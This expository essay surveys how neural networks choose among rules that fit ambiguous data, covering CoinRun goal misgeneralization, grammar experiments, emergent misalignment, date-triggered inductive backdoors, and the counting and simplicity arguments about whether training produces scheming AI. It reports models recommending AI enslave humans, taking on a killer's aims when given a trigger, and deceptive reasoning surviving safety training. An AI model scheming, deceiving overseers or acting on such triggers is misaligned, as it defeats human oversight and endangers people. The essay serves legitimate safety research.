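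$$-\ln(1-\epsilon) \;\le\; \frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(U)}+\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}}{m-1}.$$

For 1,000 examples with yes-or-no labels and $\delta=5\%$, equal weight on all functions gives $P(U)=2^{-1000}$ and an error bound of 51%, which is no better than guessing. If random networks fit the data with probability $2^{-200}$, which is still tiny, the bound drops to 14%.

This formula has no term for simplicity. The bound holds for any prior fixed before seeing the data, including that of the network with randomly flipped outputs. It depends on how much weight the prior gives to the labels that actually occur. Mingard and colleagues say that their explanation needs structured data as well as a bias. Given both, it is a good explanation, but we still need to explain why the bias matches the data. They look to the structure of nature for the answer, while Teney and colleagues suggest that researchers tried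 many designs over the years and kept the ones that worked on their data.

Pakman and colleagues point out a similar gap in the claim that solutions that generalize well fill more of weight space. Whether a solution generalizes well depends on which new inputs it will face, and the training set does not determine those inputs. The error bound has the same limitation, because it assumes that new examples come from the same source as the training examples. The classifier that recognizes water birds by the water can therefore satisfy the bound.

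## Which rule do trained networks learn when the data fit several?

An untrained network's bias is only a general tendency, so researchers can rarely use it to predict what a particular network will learn from a particular ambiguous dataset. Instead, they train the network on examples that fit two rules and then test it on inputs where the rules disagree. Although the early experiments used networks that are tiny by today's standards, they are still among the clearest because the researchers controlled every training example.

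### The coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, a character runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play it by reinforcement learning, which strengthens actions that lead to reward. The agents practiced on 100,000 randomly generated levels and were rewarded only for reaching the coin. The coin was at the right-hand end of every training level, so "go to the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" fit the training data equally well.

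The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agents still jumped and dodged competently, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Repeated training runs gave the same result. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what its training rewarded.

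Counting coins is a poor way to measure this, because a character that ignores the coin will sometimes bump into it by accident. A follow-up study, *CoinRun* (2023), trained an agent in the same way and found that it got the coin in 59% of the test levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The 3.5-point gap may only reflect the trained agent being better at staying alive.

Small changes to the training data can affect which rule agents learn. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, agents went for the coin far more often. Another team's replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spread the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level during training, and its agent could find coins anywhere.

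A maze experiment gave a less reassuring result. Researchers trained a mouse agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the mouse went to the corner anyway. They then trained new agents with the cheese at random spots in a region around the corner, so that "go to the corner" no longer fit perfectly. These agents still relied on location unless the region was quite large, so a network can learn one rule even when another fits the training data better.

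It is also hard to tell which rule an agent has learned. "Go right" and "go to the wall at the end" fit the CoinRun results equally well, so Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent ran through it in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall. But the agent has two parts, an actor that picks the moves and a critic that estimates future reward, and the critic's estimates were highest just before the wall. They did not discernibly depend on whether a coin was visible. So the actor and critic, though trained together on the same levels, had learned two different rules, and neither was the intended one.

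In another maze, the rules differed only in whether the agent followed color or shape. The agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which excluded mazes where the red line blocked the way to the gem. The training data favored neither color nor shape, so the preference must have come from the network and the training method.

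In a final experiment, the agent needed keys to open chests and earned reward only for opening them. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made them plentiful, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though half of the keys were useless. Langosco and colleagues suggest that it learned to value keys partly because picking one up happens more often than the reward, which makes it an easier signal to learn from.

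### Word order or sentence structure?

Linguists had been arguing for decades about a similar case, in which two rules fit nearly all the sentences children hear. To turn "The dog will chase the cat that can't swim" into a question, an English speaker moves "will" to the front. Two rules give this result. The word-order rule moves the first auxiliary verb (a helping verb such as "will" or "can't"). The structure rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause, which requires some grasp of the sentence's structure. The rules differ on "The dog that can't swim will bark". The structure rule gives "Will the dog that can't swim bark?", while the word-order rule gives "Can't the dog that swim will bark?" Noam Chomsky argued that children hardly ever hear sentences that distinguish the two rules, yet all learn the structure rule, so they must have an innate bias toward it.

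McCoy, Frank and Linzen tested which rule neural networks learn from ambiguous examples in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (2020). They used recurrent networks, an older design that reads one word at a time and updates an internal state. They combined three types of recurrent unit with three ways of looking back at earlier words (attention), and trained each combination 100 times. The table shows the median share of test questions that began with the word the structure rule predicts. Most of the other answers followed word order.

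| Recurrent unit | No attention | Attention by position | Attention by content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | failed the ordinary test | 43% | 64% |
| GRU | 1% | 78% | 17% |
| LSTM | 2% | 5% | 1% |

GRUs and LSTMs behaved very differently here, although engineers often treated them as interchangeable. The effect of attention also depended on the network. Attending by content rather than position pushed the simple network toward rules based on structure and the GRU toward rules based on word order.

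McCoy and colleagues explained part of the difference. An LSTM's internal values can grow without limit, which makes it easy to count words and so track their order. A GRU keeps its values between −1 and 1. When the team imposed a similar limit on the LSTM, its score rose from 5% to 43%, and when they removed the limit from the GRU, its score fell from 78% to 54%.

A second task showed that none of these networks had a general preference for structure. The networks had to put verbs into the present tense, as in "The dog near the cats barks", and could make each verb agree with its subject or with the nearest noun. The median score for the structure rule was at most 4% for every design in the table, including those that had favored structure in questions. A network that processed each sentence along its correct grammatical tree scored 99% on questions and 94% on verbs. Given wrong trees, it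 scored 5% and 7%. Another design, intended to discover trees on its own, scored 5% on both tasks.

Later work has superseded McCoy and colleagues' conclusion that a network may need built-in sentence structure to learn grammar as people do, at least from text alone. Early studies of transformers supported that conclusion, but Murty and colleagues found in 2023 that transformers can switch to the structure rule if training continues long after they have mastered the training examples.

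In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) traced much of the disagreement to what the networks were trained to predict. Some earlier teams had trained networks to produce only the question, while Murty's team had trained them to predict every word, including those of the original sentence. Transformers trained to predict every word followed the structure rule on about 75% of the English test questions, averaged over five runs, and some runs reached 100%. No run reached 100% with the same settings and any of four other objectives. A GRU, which is a recurrent network, also learned the structure rule when trained to predict every word, so the earlier failures of recurrent networks were not due only to their design.

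Ahuja and colleagues also looked inside a transformer partway through training, when it followed the structure rule on 30% of the test questions. Switching off some of its attention heads (the parts that look back at earlier words) left a network that always followed the structure rule, while switching off a different set left one that always followed word order. Both rules were present in the network through most of training. When the training data included 10,000 examples that fit only the structure rule, alongside the 100,000 ambiguous ones, the team could no longer find a word-order network inside the transformer.

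Training data that do not bear directly on the choice between rules also affect which one a network learns. Besides forming questions, the networks in these experiments had to copy some sentences unchanged. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) varied only the sentences for copying and trained 50 transformers on each version. The question examples stayed the same and fit both rules. When none of the copied sentences had a clause between the subject and its verb, all 50 networks failed to learn the structure rule for questions. When every copied sentence had such a clause, the networks strongly favored that rule. The clause separates the verb from its subject by a varying number of words, so a network that has to predict the verb can do so much better by tracking structure.

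### The same training, different rules

A *random seed* is a number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. Changing only the seed can change which rule a network learns. McCoy and colleagues trained simple recurrent networks with content-based attention and found a median score of 64% for the structure rule, but individual runs ranged from 17% to 90%.

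In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) found the same problem with a dataset that nobody had designed to be ambiguous. They trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies started from the same BERT weights and differed only in the initial weights of a small added layer and in the order of the examples.

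On new examples of the usual kind, the copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The researchers then tested them on pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". A network that checks only whether the sentences share the same words will wrongly answer that the second follows from the first. On these pairs, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, so a single copy's score on the usual test would not have shown which kind of network it was.

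The copies seem to fall into groups. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work by Juneja and colleagues, who sorted the 100 copies by which low-loss region of weight space they lay in. The resulting groups were essentially the same as when the copies were sorted by whether they used sentence structure or just matched words.

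Qin and colleagues found an even sharper split in their grammar experiments. Every run answered ordinary test questions perfectly. On questions where the rules give different answers, some runs fluctuated throughout training, but every run that stabilized ended up following the structure rule nearly 100% or nearly 0% of the time. Most runs settled on the matching rule when nearly all the training sentences for copying were of one kind, but with a more even mixture the random seed could determine the outcome.

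The variety of sentence structures also mattered. When the sentences for copying had fewer than five structures, networks memorized those structures and learned neither rule. With 5 to 20 structures they were unstable, and with 50 or more they reliably settled on a rule. Averaging over seeds can therefore be misleading, since a 50% average may not match any individual network's score.

Recent image classifiers have the same problem. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (Shamsi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examines a method that adapts a trained classifier to unlabeled, blurred photographs by making its predictions more confident. Five runs with different random seeds produced classifiers with almost equal confidence, but their accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%.

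The seed does not always matter this much. The CoinRun agents consistently ran to the right, and all 50 of Qin's transformers failed to learn the structure rule when the sentences they had to copy gave them no reason to track structure. The seed matters most when the network's bias and the rest of the data together favor the two rules almost equally.

### How more data can change the rule

The experiments so far do not give a way to calculate in advance which rule will win. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer one for rules that fit the data unequally well. Suppose we want to send someone the labels of $N$ training images in as few bits as possible. We can first send a rule $p$ for predicting the labels and then send whatever is needed to correct its predictions. The total cost is

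$$L(p) + N \times (\text{average bits per label, given } p),$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the rule. The theory is that a network learns whichever rule makes this total smallest.

For example, suppose a rule based on color takes 20 bits to describe and is right 75% of the time, while a rule based on shape takes 1,000 bits and is always right. Correcting the color rule's errors takes about 0.81 bits per image. With 100 images, the color rule and its corrections take about 101 bits, far fewer than the shape rule. But the corrections grow with every image, and after about 1,200 images the shape rule takes fewer bits. If color were right 95% of the time, the switch would happen only after about 3,400 images, and if color were always right, it would never happen.

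CoinRun was an example of that last kind, because "go right" never failed in training. On this theory, more levels with the coin in the same place would not have helped, but a few with the coin elsewhere could have.

To test the theory, Marty and colleagues trained small networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was 5 or more. In one version, the digit's shape always indicated the right answer, and its color did so 75% of the time. As predicted, networks relied on color when they had few training images and on shape when they had many.

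In a second version, more data could make the classifier worse. The label matched the digit's shape only 85% of the time. Color was useless alone, because red meant "5 or more" in half of the images and "less than 5" in the other half. But each image also had one of 100 random patterns along its edge, and the pattern revealed which half the image came from. A network that memorized all the patterns could combine them with color and get every label right. Networks relied most on shape with a medium amount of data, then switched to the patterns as the data increased. If shape is the only feature that will still work in new surroundings, a medium-sized training set gives a better classifier than a larger one.

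The team repeated the comparison with different amounts of noise and numbers of patterns. The predicted and observed switching points were close, with a correlation of 0.976. The theory predicts an abrupt switch, but real networks switched gradually, using both features for a while.

How impressive this is depends on how the team measured $L(p)$. They trained the same kind of network on data in which only one feature was informative, and added up its extra prediction loss while it was still learning:

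$$L(p) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{N} (\text{loss on example } i \text{ when first seen} - \text{loss on it after training}).$$

A rule is therefore "simple" if this network can learn it from few examples. In the terms of the earlier sections, the network and its training method are the reference machine. This definition doesn't require color to be simple in itself. The predictions could also have failed, because a network trained on two features might not have switched at the point the separate calculations predicted. But researchers must identify the features and train networks on each one before they can make a prediction. Marty and colleagues used toy images and small networks, with only two hidden layers, because the calculation takes so much computing.

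Singular learning theory, which measures how much room a solution has in weight space, predicts a similar switch. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) use it in *You Are What You Eat* to argue that a simple solution that fits less well can beat a more accurate but complex one when data are limited. Suppose the accurate solution's loss is lower by 0.01 per example but its learning coefficient, which is higher for solutions with less room, is higher by 5. Ignoring smaller terms, a Bayesian learner favors the simple solution until $0.01\,n = 5\ln n$, at about 4,200 examples. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry that the simple solution might be a crude version of what developers intended. This is a theoretical possibility, and they note that ordinary training need not find the solutions a Bayesian learner would favor.

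### Pretraining as a learned prior

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict an enormous amount of text and then *fine-tune* it, which means training it further on a much smaller dataset. The pretrained weights act as a learned prior for fine-tuning. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining already supplies part of the description of complex features, so a fine-tuned model can adopt them after fewer examples.

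Ahuja and colleagues trained all their transformers from scratch because pretraining would have hidden the effects they wanted to study. Earlier work had found that pretraining on ordinary language gives models a preference for sentence structure.

Even the random seed used in pretraining affects how a fine-tuned network generalizes. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) compared copies of BERT fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using test pairs on which word matching gives the wrong answer. Two copies gave the same answer 88% of the time when they came from the same pretraining run, and 82% of the time when they came from different runs.

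The most discussed example of a learned prior influencing how a model generalizes is *emergent misalignment*, which Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and did not mention it. These data fit both a narrow rule, to write insecure code when someone asks for code, and a broad one, to behave maliciously. To see which rule the model had learned, the researchers asked it questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

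The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to a selected set of such questions about 20% of the time. Some of its answers recommended that AI enslave humans. Betley, Warncke and colleagues call the result unexpected in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026).

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarizes two comparisons that help explain the effect. The effect did not appear after fine-tuning on secure code, or after fine-tuning on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. In the educational version the model still learned to write flawed code, so the flaws alone can't be responsible. A natural explanation is that in pretraining text, people who secretly sabotage code tend to be malicious in other ways too, while people who write flawed examples for a class do not. The fine-tuning data fit both rules, and the model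 had learned the connection between them in pretraining.

Training on wrong answers in fields other than programming can also cause broad misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on such answers in eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and math, and every dataset produced more broad misalignment than insecure code did. Subtly wrong answers had a stronger effect than obviously wrong ones. This also fits the explanation above, since a subtle error looks more like an attempt to deceive, but the difference was small.

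*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the GPT-4o experiment and found that misalignment increased on all six of its tests, with the largest increase, 23 percentage points, on a test of deception. It also fine-tuned models from four other families, ranging from 4 billion to 671 billion weights, using two seeds for each and counting an effect as consistent only if both seeds showed it. It cites an earlier study in which fine-tuning on insecure code produced no misalignment in Qwen3-32B, so these data do not always lead a model to learn the broad rule.

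The rule that GPT-4o learned is not as broad as "behave maliciously" either, since the model still answered most questions normally. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that the rate of misaligned answers rose when the setting of a question resembled programming, for example when the question had a code template around it. The rate also rose with the share of insecure code in the fine-tuning data, although for some questions it peaked at an intermediate share or jumped at a threshold. The learned rule seems to lie somewhere between the two rules, with malicious behavior more likely the more a situation resembles the training data.

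### Why the broad rule is easier to learn

Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues studied fine-tuning on bad medical advice, which also makes models broadly misaligned. They asked why models don't learn the narrow rule of giving bad advice only about medicine. Mixing in good advice on other subjects did not teach the model this rule. It learned the rule only when they added a penalty for changing its answers in other fields. When they removed the penalty and continued training, the model drifted back to the broad rule.

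They then compared the two solutions. For the same total change in the weights, the broad one fit the medical data better. Its performance on those data also fell less when they added random noise to the weights. Adding the broad solution to the original model changed the model's predictions on ordinary text more than adding the other solution did, which suggests that the broad solution uses a distinction that already mattered for predicting text.

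The first two measurements resemble the earlier idea that training favors solutions with more room in weight space, but here training starts from a pretrained network. The broad solution is close by because pretraining has already built something like a general notion of harmful behavior, which a small change in the weights can strengthen. A network with random weights has no such notion, so the same medical data could not have taught it to be malicious about anything else.

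In a follow-up, *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and others show that the broad rule need not be about harm. They fine-tuned a model to use bird names from a 19th-century book. Afterwards it often answered unrelated questions as if it were living in the 19th century, for instance describing the telegraph as a recent invention. "Use old names for birds" and "answer as someone from the 19th century would" both fit the training data, and the model often followed the second.

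Another of their experiments used a film character who is a killer in the first film and a protector in the sequels. The fine-tuning data mentioned only the years when the sequels take place, and the character was benevolent in every example. When the researchers told the model that it was the year of the first film, the model adopted the killer's aims, although neither that year nor those aims had appeared in the fine-tuning data.

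This closely resembles Goodman's "grue". The model learned a rule that changes with the date, although every example also fit the plainer rule "be benevolent". The plainer rule is surely shorter for someone who has never heard of the films. But for a model that knows them, a few clues are enough to specify the character, including the change of behavior. Ebtekar and colleagues argue that simplicity depends on the information a learner already has, which describes this case well.

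### Predicted beforehand or explained afterwards?

Langosco and colleagues, who ran the CoinRun experiment, expected agents to learn goals that correlate with reward in training and are easier to learn than the intended one. Others had proposed the maze with the cheese in the corner and the game with keys and chests in 2019 and 2020, before anyone had run them, because an agent might learn the wrong goal. But Langosco and colleagues could not tell from their expectation whether the CoinRun agent would learn to reach the wall or to move in a particular direction, and they needed the permeable wall to find out. Nor can we predict from it whether an agent will choose the yellow gem or the red line.

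Emergent misalignment is the clearest failure of prediction. Before publishing their results, Betley's team described the experiments to experts in a survey, and the experts did not predict what happened. The results were hard to predict because intuitions about simplicity support both the narrow rule and the broad one. The narrow rule seems simpler because it leaves most of the model's behavior unchanged, but the broad rule also seems simpler because "be malicious" is shorter than "be malicious, but only when writing code". If the model had learned the narrow rule, the first explanation would have seemed just as convincing as the second does now.

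The grammar experiments have the same weakness, though Ahuja and colleagues did more to address it. "Move the first auxiliary" looks like the simpler rule, and researchers could have cited that to explain why transformers seemed to follow word order. Once it was clear that transformers could learn structure, Ahuja and colleagues argued that a structural grammar is simpler if a network has to predict whole sentences. To check this on the verb task, they wrote two grammars covering 180 sentence types. The structural grammar needed 38 rules and the word-order grammar needed 63.

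They also scored the grammars by Bayes' rule, with a prior that favors small grammars. They took the method from a 2011 study of language learning, so it wasn't invented to suit their result. On the 120 sentence types that fit both rules, the structural grammar had the higher posterior, and the ranking held for all 49 variants of the prior they tried. On a smaller dataset of 12 types, a crude grammar that lets any kind of word follow any other scored highest, and transformers trained on those data showed no preference for either rule. The match between the scores and the networks' behavior is encouraging, but two datasets and a few handwritten grammars can't establish a general law.

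People have called a rule "simple" because its grammar is short, because a network learns it from few examples, or because a small change to pretrained weights is enough to produce it. They can use a measure of simplicity to make predictions that might turn out wrong only if they fix the measure in advance. The compression theory has the best record of such predictions so far, but in a very small domain, where the researchers knew all the rules worth comparing because they had built the images themselves. Someone fine-tuning a model on the names of birds has no such list, and if they wrote one, they would probably leave out "answer as if it were the 19th century".

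## Can counting or simplicity arguments predict the goals an AI acquires?

Some researchers use arguments about priors to predict what goals a future AI will have. Their main worry is *scheming*, which means behaving well in training to gain power later. The training data is ambiguous in this case because a schemer and a system that has the intended goal can earn the same reward in training.

*Scheming AIs* (Joe Carlsmith, 2023) asks which goals training would give to AI systems that pursue goals and understand their own situation. Suppose developers reward a system for collecting gold coins in each training episode. The system might collect coins because it values the coins, something closely correlated with them, or the reward. A schemer might instead value the number of paperclips that will ever exist, and collect coins because doing well in training puts it in a position to make paperclips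 later.

### Counting goals

Carlsmith sets out the counting argument roughly as follows:

1. A system that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, such as paperclips, staples or happiness over all time, provided that scheming is a good way to pursue it.
3. So there are more possible schemers that earn high reward than non-schemers that do.
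4. So, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

Carlsmith doubts the direct step from 3 to 4, which he calls the *strict* counting argument. The step relies on training being equally likely to pick any of the systems that earn high reward, which is the principle of indifference applied to goals.

Carlsmith compares this to guessing where Bob ate on Saturday. Suppose his town has 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. Equal weight on restaurants gives a 91% chance that he ate Chinese food, while equal weight on cuisines gives 33%. If Bob loves Mexican food, neither number is much use. We have no such list of possible goals. Carlsmith notes that there seem to be infinitely many, so "counting" them means choosing a measure, as it did for the cubes and the chords.

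A huge ratio of scheming goals to other goals also need not prevent training from finding a non-schemer. Most arrangements of car parts aren't a car, but people still build cars. Suppose there are $2^{100}$ scheming goals for every other goal, a ratio Carlsmith made up for illustration, and each step of gradient descent can halve the set of remaining goals. Then 100 extra steps are enough to find a non-schemer, and training a very large model may take more than a million steps. The extra steps help only if something in training favors the non-schemer, such as a slightly higher reward.

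Carlsmith finds the *hazy* version of the counting argument more persuasive. There seem to be many ways to be a schemer and still earn high reward, so without a good account of why training would avoid them all, scheming deserves substantial probability. The number of goals still matters a little. Carlsmith wouldn't give the same weight to the possibility that a system behaves well because it wants the lab's staff to get raises, since that behavior would require one particular odd goal.

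Carlsmith calls this counting argument "unprincipled and informal", and suspects that scheming may seem plausible partly because the people around him take it seriously. But in summing up the report, he says that much of the case for expecting schemers rests on some form of the counting argument.

### The same argument about overfitting

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parody of the counting argument. A network that generalizes has to compute a fairly specific function. A network that overfits (fits the training examples but fails on new ones) can do almost anything on new inputs. So more networks overfit than generalize, and by the counting argument's logic, we should expect training to produce one that overfits.

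Their example is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of inputs and 19,999 possible sums, which makes $19{,}999^{100{,}000{,}000}$ possible functions. After 992 training problems, $19{,}999^{99{,}999{,}008}$ functions still fit the data, and only one in 19,999 of those gives the right answer to any particular new problem. But networks trained on these problems generalize. The parody also implies that larger networks should do worse, because they can compute more functions, but wider networks usually do better.

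Belrose and Pope cite experiments by Tom Goldstein and colleagues showing that networks can represent functions that overfit. The experimenters trained networks with an extra reward for doing badly on held-back examples. These "poisoned" networks fit the training data almost perfectly but scored below 53% on new examples, where guessing would score 50%. Networks trained normally scored 98.5%. The poisoned networks were usually quite close to the normally trained ones in weight space, so ordinary training could have ended up at one of them but didn't.

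Belrose and Pope argue that the counting argument fails because it relies on the principle of indifference, which they reject in general. They conclude that the probability of scheming emerging spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less.

The parody refutes the strict counting argument, at least if that argument counts functions. But the 0.1% estimate doesn't follow, because when an argument for scheming fails, we return to whatever probability the other evidence supports. Carlsmith, replying to Belrose and Pope, accepts that someone using a hazy counting argument would have given overfitting a substantial probability before anyone had trained a network, and doesn't think that would have been unreasonable. The wrong prediction about overfitting tells us little about scheming unless we can identify a property that training favors and schemers lack. Simplicity is an obvious candidate, but some people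 think schemers are simpler than other models.

Pakman and colleagues summarize earlier work on why the number of overfitting functions matters so little. A learner could, in principle, draw random weights until the network fits the training data. If the right function comes up once in a million draws, the learner needs at most about a million draws on average, so it tries only about a million rivals, however many exist. A rival that is wrong on a tenth of the inputs has about a 1 in 1.4 billion chance of fitting 200 random examples. The chance that any of a million such rivals fits is less than 0.1%.

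This works because an overfitting function has to fit each new example by luck. A schemer, however, behaves well on every training example on purpose, so more examples of the same kind don't make a schemer less likely relative to an honest system. It would also do well on ordinary held-out examples. The success of deep learning is therefore strong evidence against the parody's conclusion but much weaker evidence about scheming.

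### Are goals the right thing to count?

Belrose and Pope consider a restricted principle of indifference from the philosopher Michael Huemer, which applies only to whatever is most basic in explaining the outcome. This might justify counting goals if an AI had a separate "goal slot" that directed the rest of the system. They doubt that networks will have one, because training a whole network for a task usually works better than assembling it from reusable parts. They see talk of goals as just a way of describing patterns of behavior.

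Belrose and Pope illustrate this with a frog discussed by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. The frog snaps at flies, and nearly every small black dot around it is a fly. Fodor thought there had to be an answer to whether the frog is after flies or black dots, and he attacked the theory of natural selection because selection couldn't supply one. Belrose and Pope think the frog has no precise goal to find. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) makes a related argument that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

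Carlsmith objects that some goals do explain behavior. People book flights to New York because they want to go there. And even without settling what the frog wants, we can put a black pellet in front of it and see what happens. Dropping talk of goals turns the question into one about behavior on new inputs, which the training data don't settle either. Belrose and Pope acknowledge that this kind of question remains. They still have a good point against the strict argument, because if goals are only summaries of behavior, it is hard to see why training should give each summary the same weight.

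### Counting programs instead

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, argued in a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay that they had counted the wrong things. He thinks we should count programs, or more exactly the infinite bit strings that a computer could read as programs, as with the Solomonoff prior.

Suppose a program needs 100 bits to state a simple rule that fits the data. One string in $2^{100}$ begins with those bits, and the bits after them make no difference. Suppose another program needs 200 bits to memorize the training examples, and uses the bits after those as arbitrary answers to everything else. There are many ways to choose these answers, but all the resulting strings share the same first 200 bits, so together they make up only one string in $2^{200}$. The simple rule is therefore $2^{100}$ times as probable as memorization. If we count this way, we should expect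 networks to generalize, which is what we see.

Hubinger then applies the same method to scheming. He assumes that every system consists of a model of the world, a search procedure and a goal, and that only the goal differs. Let the simplest aligned goal take $a$ bits. A deceptive goal takes $l$ bits to specify that it is some long-term goal, and $b$ more bits to specify which one. All the deceptive goals share the first $l$ bits, so

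$$\frac{P(\text{deceptive})}{P(\text{aligned})} = \frac{2^{-l}}{2^{-a}} = 2^{\,a-l}.$$

For example, let $a=30$, $l=20$ and $b=15$. Each deceptive goal takes 35 bits, which makes it 1/32 as probable as the aligned goal. But there are $2^{15}$ of them, so together they are 1,024 times as probable as the aligned goal.

Hubinger says that the three-part structure isn't very realistic and that people could dispute whether $l$ is less than $a$. He suspects that even the simplest single deceptive goal is shorter than the simplest aligned one. Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, pointed out that the calculation allows for only one goal that earns high reward without being deceptive, when there may be many, such as goals that very closely track the reward. In the example above, another 1,023 such goals at 30 bits each would make the odds even.

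Belrose answered that a prior which halves with every extra bit builds in a strong assumption about what is likely, so it isn't indifferent. Hubinger replied that the halving follows from indifference about the bits, as in the Solomonoff prior. Both are right about the mathematics, but we still need a reason to be indifferent about bits.

Belrose's more serious objection is that there's no reason to expect any of this to carry over to neural networks. Gradient descent adjusts the weights of a fixed-size network rather than searching through programs of different lengths. Belrose might even agree that the Solomonoff prior leads to scheming, but sees that as a reason not to use it as a model of deep learning.

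Hubinger said that he had brought in programs only to expose a mistake in the essay's reasoning, and that he would be happy to count settings of a network's weights instead. But he doesn't think we understand those well enough to do it. This seems to me the most important point for anyone who wants a number from the exchange, because his reply keeps counting viable as a method without supplying a count.

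### Measuring weights

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) estimates how much of the weight space around a trained network gives nearly the same outputs. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the chance that random initial weights fall in that region is about 1 in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$.

They also compared an ordinary image network with a poisoned one. The poisoned network had the larger region for much of training but the smaller one by the end, after it had begun to overfit. This supports the idea that overfitting networks make up a smaller share when we measure weights instead of counting functions.

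But each estimate covers the region around a single network, whereas the counting argument is about the total volume of all schemers' regions, and many small regions can add up to more than one big one. Scherlis and Belrose also say it is unclear how close their estimates are to the true volumes, and none of their networks had anything like a long-term goal.

Hubinger points to a different kind of evidence, from experiments in which his team trained models to behave deceptively. Later safety training removed the deceptive reasoning from small models but not from large ones. He takes this as strong evidence that training won't remove such reasoning by itself. Another commenter objected that the researchers had put the behavior there on purpose. The experiments are therefore much better evidence about whether deceptive reasoning would survive training than about whether training would produce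 it.

### Which kind of simplicity?

The simplicity argument assumes that training favors simple systems and that almost any long-term goal can motivate scheming. If so, training can select a schemer with a very simple goal, while a non-schemer may need a more complicated one, such as following instructions helpfully and honestly.

Carlsmith finds discussions of this argument "problematically vague" about what simplicity means, and distinguishes three senses:

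- *Rewriting simplicity* is the length of the program we would get by rewriting the network's algorithm in a language such as Python.
- *Parameter simplicity* is roughly how few of its weights the network uses to encode the algorithm.
- *Trivial simplicity* is just high prior probability under another name. In this sense, "the murderer is a man" is simpler than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog".

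Trivial simplicity can't support the argument, because if "schemers are simple" only means that schemers are probable, then calling them simple gives no reason to think they are probable. Belrose and Pope make much the same objection.

Rewriting simplicity depends on the programming language, just as Kolmogorov complexity depends on the reference machine. Carlsmith isn't sure this dependence is harmless, and it could easily matter if the goals differ by only a few dozen bits.

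Carlsmith mostly uses parameter simplicity, which doesn't require a choice of programming language. Training may also favor goals that are simple in this sense, because a network that uses fewer weights to represent its goal has more left for earning reward.

### The cost of pointing at a goal

Carlsmith estimates how many parameters a model could save by having a simpler goal, starting with the number needed to represent a concept such as honesty. If a model has a trillion parameters and uses at most 1% of them to represent 10,000 such concepts, each concept takes an average of at most a million parameters, or a millionth of the model.

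Even this overstates the schemer's advantage in simplicity, because a schemer also needs the concept to understand what its developers want and behave well in training. The relevant quantity is the extra complexity of using a concept as a goal once the model already has it. In a toy picture that Carlsmith takes from Hubinger, the goal is a pointer that picks out something in the model's knowledge of the world as the thing to pursue.

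Suppose the model has $2^{50}$ concepts, about a quadrillion. There are $2^{50}$ strings of 50 bits, so each concept can have its own 50-bit pointer, and an efficient code needs at most 50 bits per pointer on average. A code could also use a 1-bit pointer for one concept and 51-bit pointers for all the others. So if the simplest non-scheming goal has a pointer of about average length, the pointer to a schemer's goal can be at most around 50 bits shorter. At one parameter per bit, that difference is one part in 20 billion of a trillion-parameter model.

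Carlsmith concludes that the advantage is probably very small. But whether 50 bits is small depends on how steeply the prior falls as descriptions get longer:

| Each extra bit lowers the probability by | Effect of 50 bits on the odds |
|---|---|
| 50%, as in the Solomonoff prior | a factor of about $10^{15}$ |
| 10% | a factor of about 190 |
| 1% | a factor of about 1.7 |

Under the first of these priors, the simplest goal wins overwhelmingly, unless something else counts against it. Under the last, the saving hardly matters.

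The share of the model's capacity can also be misleading. In singular learning theory, 50 ordinary weights that have to take precise values add 25 to the learning coefficient, so for a Bayesian learner with a million examples they change the odds by a factor of $(10^6)^{25}=10^{150}$. A tiny saving in weights could therefore be decisive if everything else were exactly equal, but a difference in loss of only 0.00035 per example would cancel it out.

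Everything else probably isn't equal. Carlsmith also discusses the opposing argument that schemers have to do reasoning that other systems don't. That reasoning takes time and computation that could have been used to earn reward, and it may require extra parameters.

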